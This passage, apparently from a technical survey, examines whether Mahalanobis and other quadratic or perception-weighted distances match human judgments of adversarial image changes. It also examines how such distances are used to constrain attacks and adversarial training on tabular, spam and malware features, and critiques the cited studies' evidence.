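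Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the variances along the n principal components, and C the strength of the penalty. The theorem gives the extra loss that the attacker can cause as

(1 + 1/(Cλ₁ − 1))² + … + (1 + 1/(Cλₙ − 1))² − n

Here C has to be large enough that the attacker doesn't gain from making unlimited changes. Each bracket shows how much the attacker stretches an input's deviation from its class average in that direction. In the worked example, with C = 2, the attacker stretches the deviation by 0.5% in the direction that brightens both pixels, where the variance is 100, and doubles it in the direction that brightens one pixel and darkens the other, where the variance is 1. The extra loss is 1.01 + 4 − 2 = 3.01.

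If the same total variance were spread equally, each direction would have a variance of 50.5 and the extra loss would be about 0.04, which is 75 times smaller. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, equal spreading always gives the smallest loss. When the variance is spread equally, the Mahalanobis distance is a rescaled Euclidean distance. The more the two distances disagree, the more damage an attacker can do with a change of small Euclidean length.

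A second theorem describes what happens when the classifier trains against such attacks. For small budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, it learns a variance of

λ/2 + t + √(tλ + λ²/4)

in place of each true variance λ, where t grows with the attacker's budget. If t is 1, for example, the variances of 100 and 1 become about 102 and 2.6. The classifier now treats the low-variance direction as noisier than it is and relies on it less, even though that direction helps with classification. In this way, its distance moves towards the attacker's.

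Both theorems compare the data with a distance that researchers chose, and neither involves measurements of human vision. They would also hold, after a change of coordinates, if the attacker's penalty used some other fixed matrix. They therefore do not show that being closer to the data makes the Mahalanobis distance closer to human perception.

An experiment in the same paper suggests how far the data and human perception can diverge. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 training photographs until an ordinary network gave each one a randomly chosen label, and then attached that wrong label to the photograph. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of untouched test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. To a person, the training labels would have looked wrong, so the changes must have contained patterns that help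 to identify the categories but that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether people could see these changes, though they describe the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

If a classifier relies on low-variance directions, attacks should leave traces in those directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for such traces by whitening each picture and measuring the spread of its last coordinates. These belong to the principal components with the lowest variance, so an unusually wide spread also means a large contribution to m, the distance from the centre. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen altered picture scored higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, which would be 50% for a useless detector.

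| Pictures | Coordinates used | Fast gradient sign attack | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th to last | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to last | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 700th to last | 100% | 100% |

Every MNIST digit altered by the fast gradient sign attack scored more than 10 billion standard deviations away from the average unaltered digit. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced this to border pixels that are almost always zero, which leave the last 74 principal components with less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Their own attack produced no detectable difference on CIFAR.

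Attacks may not generally concentrate in the lowest-variance components. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) breaks down attacks on three models for each of four tasks and finds that the share per component is largest in the middle of the range. Its results still support the finding that attacks mostly avoid the directions in which the data vary most.

Near-constant pixels cause a more basic problem, because the formula divides by the variance in each direction. A variance close to zero gives its direction a very large weight, and a variance of exactly zero leaves Σ without an inverse. The usual remedy is to regularise, for example by adding a small number α to every variance, but the distance then depends heavily on α.

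Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. One change raises a border pixel that is always black by one brightness level, 1/255. Another changes a central pixel with a variance of 0.1 by 0.5. If we ignore correlations between pixels, the Mahalanobis distances of the two changes are as follows.

| α | Border pixel, one level | Central pixel, half the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 1.6 |
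| 10⁻¹⁰ | 392 | 1.6 |

Nobody would see the change to the border pixel, yet it counts as the larger of the two changes when α is 10⁻⁶ and as about 250 times larger when α is 10⁻¹⁰. If α is much larger than all the variances, every direction gets nearly the same weight, so the measure is approximately a rescaled Euclidean distance. Some researchers drop the components with almost no variance, which gives those components a weight of zero, so an attacker could turn the whole border white without increasing the measured distance.

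Having too little data has the same effect as constant pixels. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a covariance matrix computed from 50,000 such pictures has zero variance in at least 100,529 directions. The regularisation therefore sets the weights for about two thirds of all directions. The data contain no information about which α matches human perception, so choosing α on that basis would require the perceptual experiments that this distance was meant to avoid.

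### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether a Mahalanobis distance computed from image data predicts when people detect adversarial changes. Sen and colleagues considered alternatives to the p-norms, including earth mover's distance (the least work needed to turn one picture into the other by moving brightness around) and distances inside a neural network, but not the Mahalanobis distance.

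Their thresholds still allow a rough check, which favours the Mahalanobis distance in one respect. People tolerated a much greater Euclidean length when a whole picture faded than when a few scattered pixels changed. Fading is mostly a broad change that follows the picture's light and dark areas, so the Mahalanobis distance gives it a low weight. It gives scattered pixel changes a high weight because they contain a lot of fine detail.

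The results for colour, however, count against the Mahalanobis distance. On the panda, people noticed scattered changes to red alone only at about 1.9 times the strength at which they noticed the same number of changes shared among all three colours. In most photographs, a pixel's red, green and blue values rise and fall together, so changing red alone goes against the pattern of the data. Suppose the three values have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, they move in the same direction when all three change, and the pixels are far enough apart not to affect one another. If people noticed both kinds of change at the same Mahalanobis distance, they would notice the red changes at about 0.23 times the strength needed for the others.

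The correlation of 0.9 is a guess, but any positive correlation gives a predicted ratio below 1, so the prediction is wrong in direction as well as size. This is one comparison on one photograph, and a covariance matrix from real pictures would be more complicated. For a proper test, participants could use the same arrow-key procedure on pairs of changes with equal Mahalanobis distances. The researchers would have to fix the image collection and α beforehand, or they could adjust either one until the distance appeared to fit.

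## Distances weighted by human sensitivity

The Mahalanobis formula works with any matrix that gives every change a positive size, so researchers can replace the data covariance with a matrix that describes human observers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgements made under uncertainty, leads to the same formula with a different matrix.

### Noise inside the observer

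A nerve cell's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. Let r be the vector of responses of the observer's nerve cells. Suppose that r has mean μ for the original picture and μ + Δμ for the altered one, with Gaussian noise of covariance Σ in both cases. The observer has to judge from r alone which picture is in view.

One strategy is to add up the responses with some set of weights w and check whether the total is high or low. The totals for the two pictures differ by wᵀΔμ on average, and noise gives each total a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). Dividing the first by the second gives the discriminability, d′ ("d prime"):

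d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣw)

Noisy responses should get little weight. The best choice is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which gives

d′² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance between the two average responses, and no other strategy does better with this kind of noise. In a forced-choice test, a d′ of 0 means 50% correct, 1 means 76% and 2 means 92%.

For example, suppose two responses have independent noise, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. A change that raises the first by 4 and a change that raises the second by 1 are equally visible, each with a d′ of 1. A change that does both has a d′ of √2, and people would pick it out 84% of the time.

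The data covariance describes variation across photographs, while Σ describes variation in one observer's responses to repeated views of the same photograph, so distances based on the two can differ greatly. For example, the Mahalanobis distance computed from data gives very fine detail a huge weight, but if the eye can't resolve that detail, Δμ and d′ are both zero.

### Covariances from people's judgements

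Nobody can record all the responses in r, so researchers usually have to infer a matrix for people from what people report. This introduces a third covariance matrix.

| Covariance of | What varies | Large variance in a direction means that |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the pictures in a collection | photographs often differ in that direction |
| Sensory noise | one observer's responses to the same picture | random fluctuation hides changes to those responses |
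| Human judgements | the changes that people find just noticeable | people need a large change before they see it |

Suppose a change δ becomes just noticeable when δᵀWδ = 1, where W is the perceptual matrix. The just-noticeable changes then form an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where people are least sensitive. If researchers sample these changes so that they are evenly spread once the ellipsoid is rescaled to a sphere, their covariance matrix is W⁻¹/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The inverse is nW, so the Mahalanobis distance computed from these judgements equals the perceived size times √n.

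Imai and colleagues (2001) estimated covariances for colour from just-noticeable differences. Colour suits the method because human sensitivity to a colour change depends on the direction of the change, as David MacAdam measured in 1942, and because a colour has only three coordinates. Its covariance matrix therefore contains only six distinct numbers. The matrix for one of Sen's photographs, which has 268,203 values, would contain about 36 billion.

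The method also depends on which changes the researchers test. If they test many changes in lightness and few in hue, the collected changes will vary a lot in lightness, and the inverse matrix will give lightness too little weight even if people are very sensitive to it. Fitting W directly to the thresholds avoids this problem because each threshold then measures sensitivity in its own direction.

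### A wall and a bed of gravel

Like the data covariance, a single matrix estimated from human sensitivity assigns a given change the same distance on every picture. If people notice grain when it reaches 2 brightness levels on a plain wall but only when it reaches 8 on gravel, no fixed matrix can predict both thresholds.

The theory of the noisy observer doesn't have this defect, because responses need not rise in proportion to the pixel values. Let f(x) be the average response to picture x. A small change δ alters it by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is a table of how steeply each response changes with each pixel value. Putting this into the formula for d′² gives

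d′² ≈ δᵀW(x)δ, with W(x) = J(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹J(x)

*Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) uses this matrix to describe how sensitive a model is near a given picture. It is the Fisher information matrix of the responses, a standard statistical measure of how much information a noisy signal carries about small changes in its source.

For example, suppose an observer's response to a grey patch is the logarithm of its brightness, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A change reaches a d′ of 1 when it raises the brightness by about 2%, which is 1 level on a patch of brightness 50 and 4 levels on a patch of brightness 200. The noise is the same in both cases, but W(x) gives a one-level change a sixteenth as much weight on the brighter patch.

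### The most and least visible distortions

The matrix W(x) is too large to measure, and for an ordinary photograph it is too large to store. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested a model's version of it with only two changes per picture. They computed the changes that the model is most and least sensitive to, then measured how strong each had to be for people to see it.

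These two changes are eigenvectors of the matrix, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, and the model's predicted threshold along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the model predicts that people need ten times as much of the least visible distortion as of the most visible one to notice it.

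To find the most and least visible directions, Berardino and colleagues started with a picture of random noise, then repeatedly multiplied it by the matrix and rescaled the result. Each multiplication stretches the most visible direction more than the others, until almost nothing else is left. They then subtracted the largest eigenvalue from every entry on the matrix's diagonal, so that the new matrix stretches the least visible direction most, and ran the procedure again. A computer can do these multiplications without storing the matrix.

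The six photographs were greyscale, each 18 degrees of visual angle across. In each trial, a participant saw the original and the distorted version for one second each, in random order with a half-second gap, and said which looked more distorted. The researchers ran 120 trials per distortion and defined the threshold as the strength at which the participant was right 75% of the time. A model's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the threshold for its least visible distortion to the threshold for its most visible one, averaged over photographs and participants.

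A model scores zero if people find its two distortions equally easy to see. It scores well if it finds directions that differ in visibility, but the score does not measure whether they differ by as much as the model predicts. For comparison, the researchers included plain Euclidean distance, with random noise as its distortions. Its W is the identity matrix, so it predicts that every direction is equally visible.

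With ten participants, they tested six layers of VGG16, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. Two of the earlier layers gave the best predictions, and the deeper layers did worse. Distortions predicted to be most visible were easier for people to see when they were computed from deeper layers, but so, in general, were those predicted to be least visible. A network can name objects without keeping a lot of what people see. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the picture has pixels, so some visible changes are bound to leave its outputs almost the same.

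Berardino and colleagues then fitted six other models to a database of human ratings of distorted pictures and tested them on 19 people. Four were versions of a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. They differ mainly in gain control, which divides a cell's response by the average brightness or contrast nearby.

| Model | Design | Correlation with ratings of new pictures | Result with human thresholds |
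|---|---|---|---|
| On-Off | two channels, gain control for brightness and contrast | 0.82 | best |
| LGG | one channel, gain control for brightness and contrast | 0.83 | second |
| LG | one channel, gain control for brightness | 0.74 | third |
| LN | one channel, no gain control | 0.66 | worst of these four |
| VGG-IQA | weighted sum of differences in 13 layers of VGG16 | 0.84 | below the three models with gain control |
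| CNN | general four-layer network | 0.86 | below the three models with gain control |

The network with the highest correlation was one of the weaker models in the threshold test. It has 436,908 adjustable parameters, compared with 12 for the On-Off model, and it had probably learned to rate the kinds of distortion in the database without learning what makes changes visible in general. This network and VGG-IQA both did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, which had not been fitted to human ratings. A high correlation with ratings is therefore weak evidence that a distance will match human perception of an attacker's changes, since the attacker can look for changes unlike any in the database.

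Gain control also explains why added grain is easier to see on the wall than on gravel. It divides the response to the grain by the local contrast, which is high on gravel, so the response shrinks. The wall has hardly any contrast, so the same grain produces a strong response.

Six pictures is a small sample, and two models can share their most and least visible distortions while their predictions differ for everything in between. Feather and colleagues therefore search for a pair of distortions whose relative visibility differs as much as possible across several models' predictions. Random distortions don't work, because the models' predictions for them are almost the same. They applied the method to the same four models, scaled each pair so that one of the models would be equally sensitive to both distortions, and inspected the resulting pictures. With the scaling for LG, one distortion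 was obvious and the other invisible. With the scaling for LGG, the visibility of the two was reversed. Both distortions were visible with the scaling for the full model, but also with the scaling for LN, which had come last of the four in the earlier experiment. This was an informal inspection of a single photograph, so it does not overturn the thresholds from 19 people, but it suggests that the order of the simpler models depends on which distortions researchers test.

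### Hiding changes in busy regions

Attackers have tried much simpler weights that also vary with the picture. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) start from contrast masking, the finding that people are less sensitive to changes where the picture already varies a lot. To illustrate this, they changed ten pixels by the same amount in two places in one photograph. The changes were hard to see on a cluttered desk but stood out on a plain black bag.

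Luo and colleagues take the standard deviation SD(xᵢ) of the 3 × 3 block of pixels around pixel i and define the distance as

D = δ₁/SD(x₁) + δ₂/SD(x₂) + …

where δᵢ is the size of the change to pixel i. If the standard deviation is 0.2 on gravel and 0.005 on a wall, a change of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the distance on gravel and 20 on the wall. The weights resemble those in a Mahalanobis distance, but the variation is among neighbouring pixels in one picture and not among pictures in a collection. The distance also adds up the changes without squaring them, so it is a weighted 1-norm and not a quadratic distance.

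Their attack selects pixels where a change would do much to fool the network but add little to D. It changes 20 of them by 0.01, recalculates and repeats. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had an average distance of 51.98, compared with 92.25 for Papernot's attack, which changes pixels to their extreme values. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that D reflects how similar pictures look, but their attack was designed to keep D low and Papernot's was not, so theirs would have had the lower distance even if D had nothing to do with human vision. They print example pictures in which their changes are the hardest to see, but they did not test participants.

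The formula fails on uniform backgrounds, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. The standard deviation there is zero, so the weight is infinite, implying that people can see any change there, however faint. In fact, people can't see changes below a certain contrast, even on a blank field. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation would fix this, and researchers could estimate the constant from visibility thresholds.

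In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020), Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues tested people using a related weight. They measured how busy a region is by its entropy, which is high when many shades of grey are about equally common. Entropy and variance can rank regions differently. A region split evenly between black and white by a sharp border has the largest possible variance but an entropy of only 1 bit, because it contains just two shades. A region with 32 neighbouring shades in equal amounts has an entropy of 5 bits but a standard deviation of only about 9 levels out of 255. An attacker would therefore hide changes at the border if using variance, but in the soft shading if using entropy.

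Göpfert and colleagues took 80 photographs and altered each in two ways until a network gave it a wrong label they had chosen, with 99% confidence. One attack could change the whole picture, and the other only pixels in regions whose entropy was above a fixed value. Each of the 35 participants saw 240 pairs, in which every original appeared next to itself and next to each of its two altered versions. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and the participant then clicked "Identical" or "Different".

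People judged the original and altered versions identical less than half the time for the ordinary attack and more than half the time for the attack that used entropy. The difference was very large (Cohen's d of about 2.29). A third of the pairs really were identical, and people almost always recognised them, so a general habit of answering "Identical" or "Different" cannot explain the result.

The hidden changes were still sometimes visible. In one test by Göpfert and colleagues, participants called the entropy-based versions identical significantly less often than they did the truly identical pairs. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that people did not perceive these pictures as different from the originals. The researchers also mention faint traces around strong edges.

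The researchers required both attacks to reach the same confidence but did not give them equal Euclidean lengths. An attack confined to part of a picture usually has to change the pixels there more strongly, so the hidden version may well have been harder to see despite larger changes to individual pixels. Comparing pairs of attacks with equal lengths would have shown how much of the effect came from placement.

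### What would refute every quadratic distance

Sen's thresholds rule out every p-norm, but they can't rule out a quadratic distance whose matrix researchers are free to choose. None of the ten changes to each photograph is a linear combination of the others, so some matrix fits all the thresholds exactly, whatever their values. Adding more such changes wouldn't rule out this distance either, because the matrix has billions of adjustable numbers.

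To test quadratic distances in general, researchers need changes that are combinations of one another. Let q(v) = vᵀWv be the squared size of a change v. Whatever the matrix W, any two changes u and v satisfy

q(u + v) + q(u − v) = 2q(u) + 2q(v)

This is the parallelogram law. Expanding the left-hand side gives 2uᵀWv from the first term and −2uᵀWv from the second, so the interaction between u and v cancels.

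Suppose that u and v are perpendicular and each has a Euclidean length of 1, and that people notice u once it is 2 units long and v once it is 4 units long. If a change is just noticeable when its squared size is 1, then q(u) = 1/2² = 0.25 and q(v) = 1/4² = 0.0625. The right-hand side is therefore 0.625. The combinations u + v and u − v have a length of √2, and shortening them to length 1 halves their squared sizes. If people notice the two combinations at lengths t₁ and t₂, any quadratic distance requires

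1/t₁² + 1/t₂² = 0.3125

The table shows what different rules for combining u and v would predict.

| How the two parts combine | t₁ | t₂ | 1/t₁² + 1/t₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, no interaction | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.3125 |
| Quadratic, with one possible interaction | 2 | 4 | 0.3125 |
| Weighted sum, as in Luo's distance | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.5625 |
| People notice only when one part reaches its own threshold | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

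If the interaction makes one combination easier to see, it must make the other harder. If people noticed both combinations at 1.89 or both at 2.83, no matrix could fit the results for that photograph. Letting the matrix vary from picture to picture, as W(x) does, would not help, because all four thresholds come from the same original photograph.

A quadratic distance also gives v and −v the same size, so it would not match human perception if people noticed a speck 10 levels brighter than its surroundings but noticed a darker speck only when it was 15 levels darker.

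The test needs precise measurements. The predictions of 2.53 and 2.83 differ by only 12%, and in the arrow-key procedure a participant could produce a gap of that size by being slightly more cautious about one kind of change, so forced-choice trials are better suited to the test. Researchers would also have to apply the test to each person's data separately, because averaging across people can wrongly rule out a quadratic distance. Suppose one person notices u at 2 and v at 4, another notices u at 4 and v at 2, and both notice the two combinations at 2.53. Each person fits a quadratic distance perfectly, but the averages for u and v are both 3, which would require the sum to be 0.222 when it is 0.3125.

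Passing the test would support a quadratic distance only for changes near the threshold. The formula for W(x) assumes that the responses change in proportion to δ, which is reasonable for small changes but may not hold for obvious ones.

### Predicting sensitivity from the probability of a picture

Measuring people's sensitivity to image changes in enough directions is laborious, so researchers keep returning to image statistics, but with more flexible tools than a single covariance matrix. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the sensitivity predicted from the probability of images and the sensitivity of computed quality scores, which stand in for people. The prediction therefore accounts for about 59% of the variation in the scores' sensitivity, but it is unknown how much of the variation in people's sensitivity it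 would account for.

A rule based only on the probability of the original picture can predict that changes are easier to see in one picture than in another, but not that people will notice scattered specks sooner than a fading of the same picture with the same Euclidean length. The original picture's probability is the same in both cases. To predict the difference, a distance needs to depend on how the probability changes in different directions around the picture.

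Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, get this information from a denoiser, a network trained to remove random noise from pictures. They add the same noise to two pictures x₁ and x₂ and let the denoiser try to recover each. Let e(x) be the denoiser's error, which is the original minus the recovered picture. Their information-estimation metric compares the errors:

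IEM² = ∫₀^Γ E‖e(x₁) − e(x₂)‖² dγ

Here γ is the strength of the picture relative to the noise, E is the average over many samples of noise, and Γ is the largest γ included in the calculation. The best possible denoiser uses what pictures usually look like, so its errors reflect the statistics of the data. Ohayon and colleagues prove that the result is a true distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

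They also prove that it equals the Mahalanobis distance if Γ is infinite and the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. A change of size c along a principal component with variance λ makes the two errors differ by c/(1 + γλ), because the best denoiser for Gaussian data pulls each noisy picture towards the average. Squaring this difference and adding it up over all values of γ gives c²/λ, which is that component's share of the squared Mahalanobis distance.

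If Γ is finite, the same calculation gives

c² / (λ + 1/Γ)

so stopping early has the same effect as adding 1/Γ to every variance. This is the regularisation that a Mahalanobis distance needs anyway when some variances are close to zero. For most of their comparisons with human ratings, Ohayon and colleagues set Γ to 1/4. With Gaussian data, that would add 4 to every variance. A component with a variance of 0.01 would get a weight of about 0.25 instead of 100, which greatly reduces the excessive weight that the plain Mahalanobis distance gives to fine detail.

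Real photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the new distance behaves like a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix changes from picture to picture. In a photograph of clear blue sky, the denoiser can easily separate noise from the picture, so adding a little grain produces a large distance. In a photograph of gravel, it can't separate them as well, so the distance should be smaller. The metric thus predicts a form of masking without being fitted to data from human observers.

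Ohayon and colleagues trained the denoiser on ImageNet photographs and compared the metric with 11 other measures on three databases of distorted pictures that people had rated. They used rank correlation to test how closely each measure's ordering of the pictures matched people's. The metric was competitive with the best measures fitted to human ratings. It did poorly on a fourth database, which contains textures. There, people are supposed to judge two different photographs of the same kind of leaves or brickwork as more similar than a sharp photograph and its blurred copy. A variant that also accounts for how much more probable one picture is than the other did well on textures but poorly on the first three databases. A version with an extra part fitted to human data did well on all four.

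The researchers used Γ = 1/4 for the ordinary databases and Γ = 1,000,000 for the textures, and they say there is still no principle for choosing Γ. If they chose these values after seeing how well the metric matched the ratings, then the metric was partly fitted to human judgments, though far less than a network with thousands of fitted weights.

The 11 measures included the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks the altered versions of a picture in the same order as Euclidean distance, but no Mahalanobis distance. The results therefore don't show how well a single covariance matrix with 4 added to every variance would have done, or how much of the metric's success comes from adapting to each picture. Testing this on the same databases would take little computation.

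In another experiment, Ohayon and colleagues fixed the Euclidean length of a change and searched for the versions nearest to and farthest from the original according to their metric. The largest changes moved the values of a 256 × 256 picture by about 32% of the brightness range (root mean square), a Euclidean length of about 140. That is about four times as much per value as the largest budget used by Gaziv and colleagues. The farthest versions were covered in unstructured noise. The researchers judged that the nearest versions kept the structure of the original and had no obvious flaws, while the nearest versions according to other measures had unnatural marks. They did not ask participants to confirm this.

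The ratings in these databases cover blur, compression, noise and similar damage, most of it plainly visible, so a good rank correlation doesn't show that the metric predicts when a change first becomes noticeable. Ohayon and colleagues also didn't test the metric on adversarial perturbations. Using it as the limit in an attack or a defence would take a lot of computation, because each distance requires running the denoiser at many noise levels, and an attack recomputes the distance after every step.

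## Mahalanobis distance for tables and malware features

Every number in a loan application is visible, so anyone who compares two versions can see that an applicant's stated income has risen from 41,000 to 41,500. A small perturbation budget can hide noise in a photograph, but no budget hides a change like this. Researchers who call a change to a table "imperceptible" usually mean that the altered record looks plausible to someone who has never seen the original. Such a record is the equivalent of an inconspicuous photograph.

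In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) describe a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan that the model would otherwise reject. The application must still look credible to an expert who might check it. The researchers point out that most people can tell what a photograph shows, but judging a table takes expertise, so a fair test of plausibility needs people who know the field.

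A malware detector receives a list of numbers computed from a file, such as how often each byte value occurs, and hardly anyone would read through thousands of them. The attacker mainly needs the file to keep doing its harm, so a list is plausible if some working malicious file could produce it. That depends on how files are built rather than on what people notice.

### One applicant, four false records

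Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give age and number of dependants as an example of features that go together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average applicant is 40 and has two dependants, that the standard deviations are 10 years and one dependant, and that the correlation is 0.6. A change that moves age by u standard deviations and dependants by v then has a squared Mahalanobis length of

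d² = (u² − 1.2uv + v²) / 0.64

The applicant in this example is 30 and has one dependant, which is 1.12 from the average by the Mahalanobis distance.

| False record | Euclidean length of the change, in standard deviations | Mahalanobis length of the change | Mahalanobis distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40, two dependants | 1.41 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Age 20, two dependants | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
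| Age 30, two dependants | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Age 37, 1.7 dependants | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

The first two records both change the age by ten years and add a dependant, but only the second breaks the correlation, which doubles its Mahalanobis length. That seems right for judging which record looks more usual, but a loan officer who checks the applicant's passport will catch both. The third record has the correct age, so checking the passport won't reveal the change, yet its Mahalanobis length is greater than the first record's. The fourth has the shortest Mahalanobis length, although its value of 1.7 dependants is impossible.

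### Training against covariance-shaped changes

Erdemir and colleagues wanted to make models harder to fool by training them on altered records. They replaced the usual limit on the size of a change δ with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that makes some changes count for more than others. If ΩᵀΩ equals the inverse covariance matrix, the Euclidean length of Ωδ is the Mahalanobis length of the change. They computed the covariance either from all the training data or only from the class that an attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. They also tried matrices that weight each feature separately. Two of these allowed larger changes to features that matter more for the model's answer, measured by correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its features. Another, for malware, allowed changes only to features that known attacks affect.

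They tested the method on Windows malware (2,381 features per file), loan applications (12 per applicant) and Twitter spam accounts (31 per account). For a fair comparison, they set the budgets so that the training changes had about the same average Euclidean length. The table shows the share of altered malicious files, bad credit risks or spammers that the models still caught.

| Task | Average Euclidean length in training | Ordinary training | Euclidean limit | Mahalanobis limit, imitated class |
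|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73% | 86.3% | 89% |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Loans | 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 69% |
| Loans | 1 | 60% | 70.6% | 71% |
| Spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Spam | 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

The Mahalanobis limit usually helped, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly ten percentage points, but it did slightly worse in one spam test. The loan results are the weakest evidence. The advantage of 2.6 points there amounts to about four of the 155 altered applications. The ordinary network was right on only 69.7% of unaltered applications, and approving everyone would probably have done as well, because 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks.

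Erdemir and colleagues attribute the improvement to more realistic training examples, but their other results suggest that this explains at most part of it. In the spam task, the Mahalanobis limit also helped against standard attacks that don't account for correlations. At an average training length of 1, it raised the share of spammers caught under one such attack from 53% to 89%. Even when average lengths are equal, the Mahalanobis limit may also allow some very long changes in directions where the data vary a lot. Enforcing the Euclidean and Mahalanobis limits together mostly gave results between those for each limit alone, so longer changes probably account for only some of the advantage.

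### A theorem about consistency

To connect the Mahalanobis limit with realism, Erdemir and colleagues assume that the records of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. They call an altered record γ-consistent if its probability density is at least γ. For n features, the logarithm of the density at a point z is

log f(z) = C − ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z, with C = −log((2π)^(n/2)|Σ|^(1/2))

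Their theorem links a Mahalanobis length of at most ε to a density of at least e^(C − ε²/2). But in the proof, this is the density of the change δ, not of the applicant's altered record. The theorem therefore shows that a short change is likely under a Gaussian centred on zero, but not that the altered record is likely.

The difference matters even if the data are Gaussian. Turning the 30-year-old into a 20-year-old with two dependants is a change of length 2.24, for which the theorem's formula gives 8.2% of the peak density. The resulting false record is 2.50 from the average and has only 4.4% of the peak density. An untouched record of a 20-year-old with four dependants lies 4.47 from the average but would get the highest possible score, because its δ is zero.

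It is still true, though weaker, that a change that is small in Mahalanobis distance can't move a record much farther from the average, so a record that starts near the average stays fairly near it. Whether that makes the record plausible depends on the Gaussian assumption, as Erdemir and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an applicant can only have a whole number of dependants, but a Gaussian gives the applicant with 1.7 dependants a higher density than the real applicant.

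As further evidence of realism, the paper reports that the squared Mahalanobis length of the changes to spam accounts averaged 1.28 with its method and 2.1 with the Euclidean limit. The method is designed to keep this number small, so the comparison isn't an independent check.

### Seven properties of a plausible change

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single distance is enough and proposes seven properties.

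| Property | What it requires | How they assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The record stays close to the original | p-norms |
| Sparsity | Few features change | number of changed features |
| Deviation | The record fits the distribution of the data | Mahalanobis distance |
| Sensitivity | Features that vary little stay nearly the same | each change divided by the feature's standard deviation, then added up |
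| Immutability | Fixed attributes, such as race, do not change | examples and general knowledge |
| Feasibility | Values stay within a realistic range | examples and medical reference ranges |
| Feature interdependency | Related features agree with each other | examples |

The sensitivity score adapts Luo's pixel weights by replacing variation among neighbouring pixels with variation among records. He and colleagues describe deviation as how well a record fits the data, which would require measuring the record's distance from the average. Their formula instead measures the length of the change, as Erdemir's limit does.

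In tests of five attacks on three kinds of model and five datasets, no attack had both the highest success rate and the best imperceptibility scores. For attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change, successful changes tended to be larger than unsuccessful ones.

This is hard to interpret because an attack counted as a success if the model's answer after the change differed from the true label, even if the model had already been wrong. The table compares the attacks' success rates with the models' performance without any attack.

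| Dataset | Logistic regression: accuracy with no attack | Logistic regression: success of the fast gradient sign attack | Linear support vector model: errors with no attack | Linear support vector model: success of the Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 85.3% | 85.0% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| German Credit | 80.5% | 80.7% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 79.6% | 79.3% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
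| Diabetes | 76.6% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| Breast Cancer | 98.2% | 96.9% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack apparently did almost nothing to the support vector model, since its "successes" match the errors the model already made. He et al. excluded this combination from their comparison of imperceptibility. The fast gradient sign attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer. Reversing a wrong answer makes it right, which counted as a failure, so the attack's success rate was close to the model's accuracy.

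If the attacks that look for the smallest change did the same, many of their "unsuccessful" examples were records the model had already misclassified. Such records often lie near the model's decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the model's answer. This could explain why the unsuccessful examples had smaller changes than the successful ones. A trade-off is still likely, because a tighter limit leaves an attacker fewer options, but this comparison is poor evidence of how strong it is.

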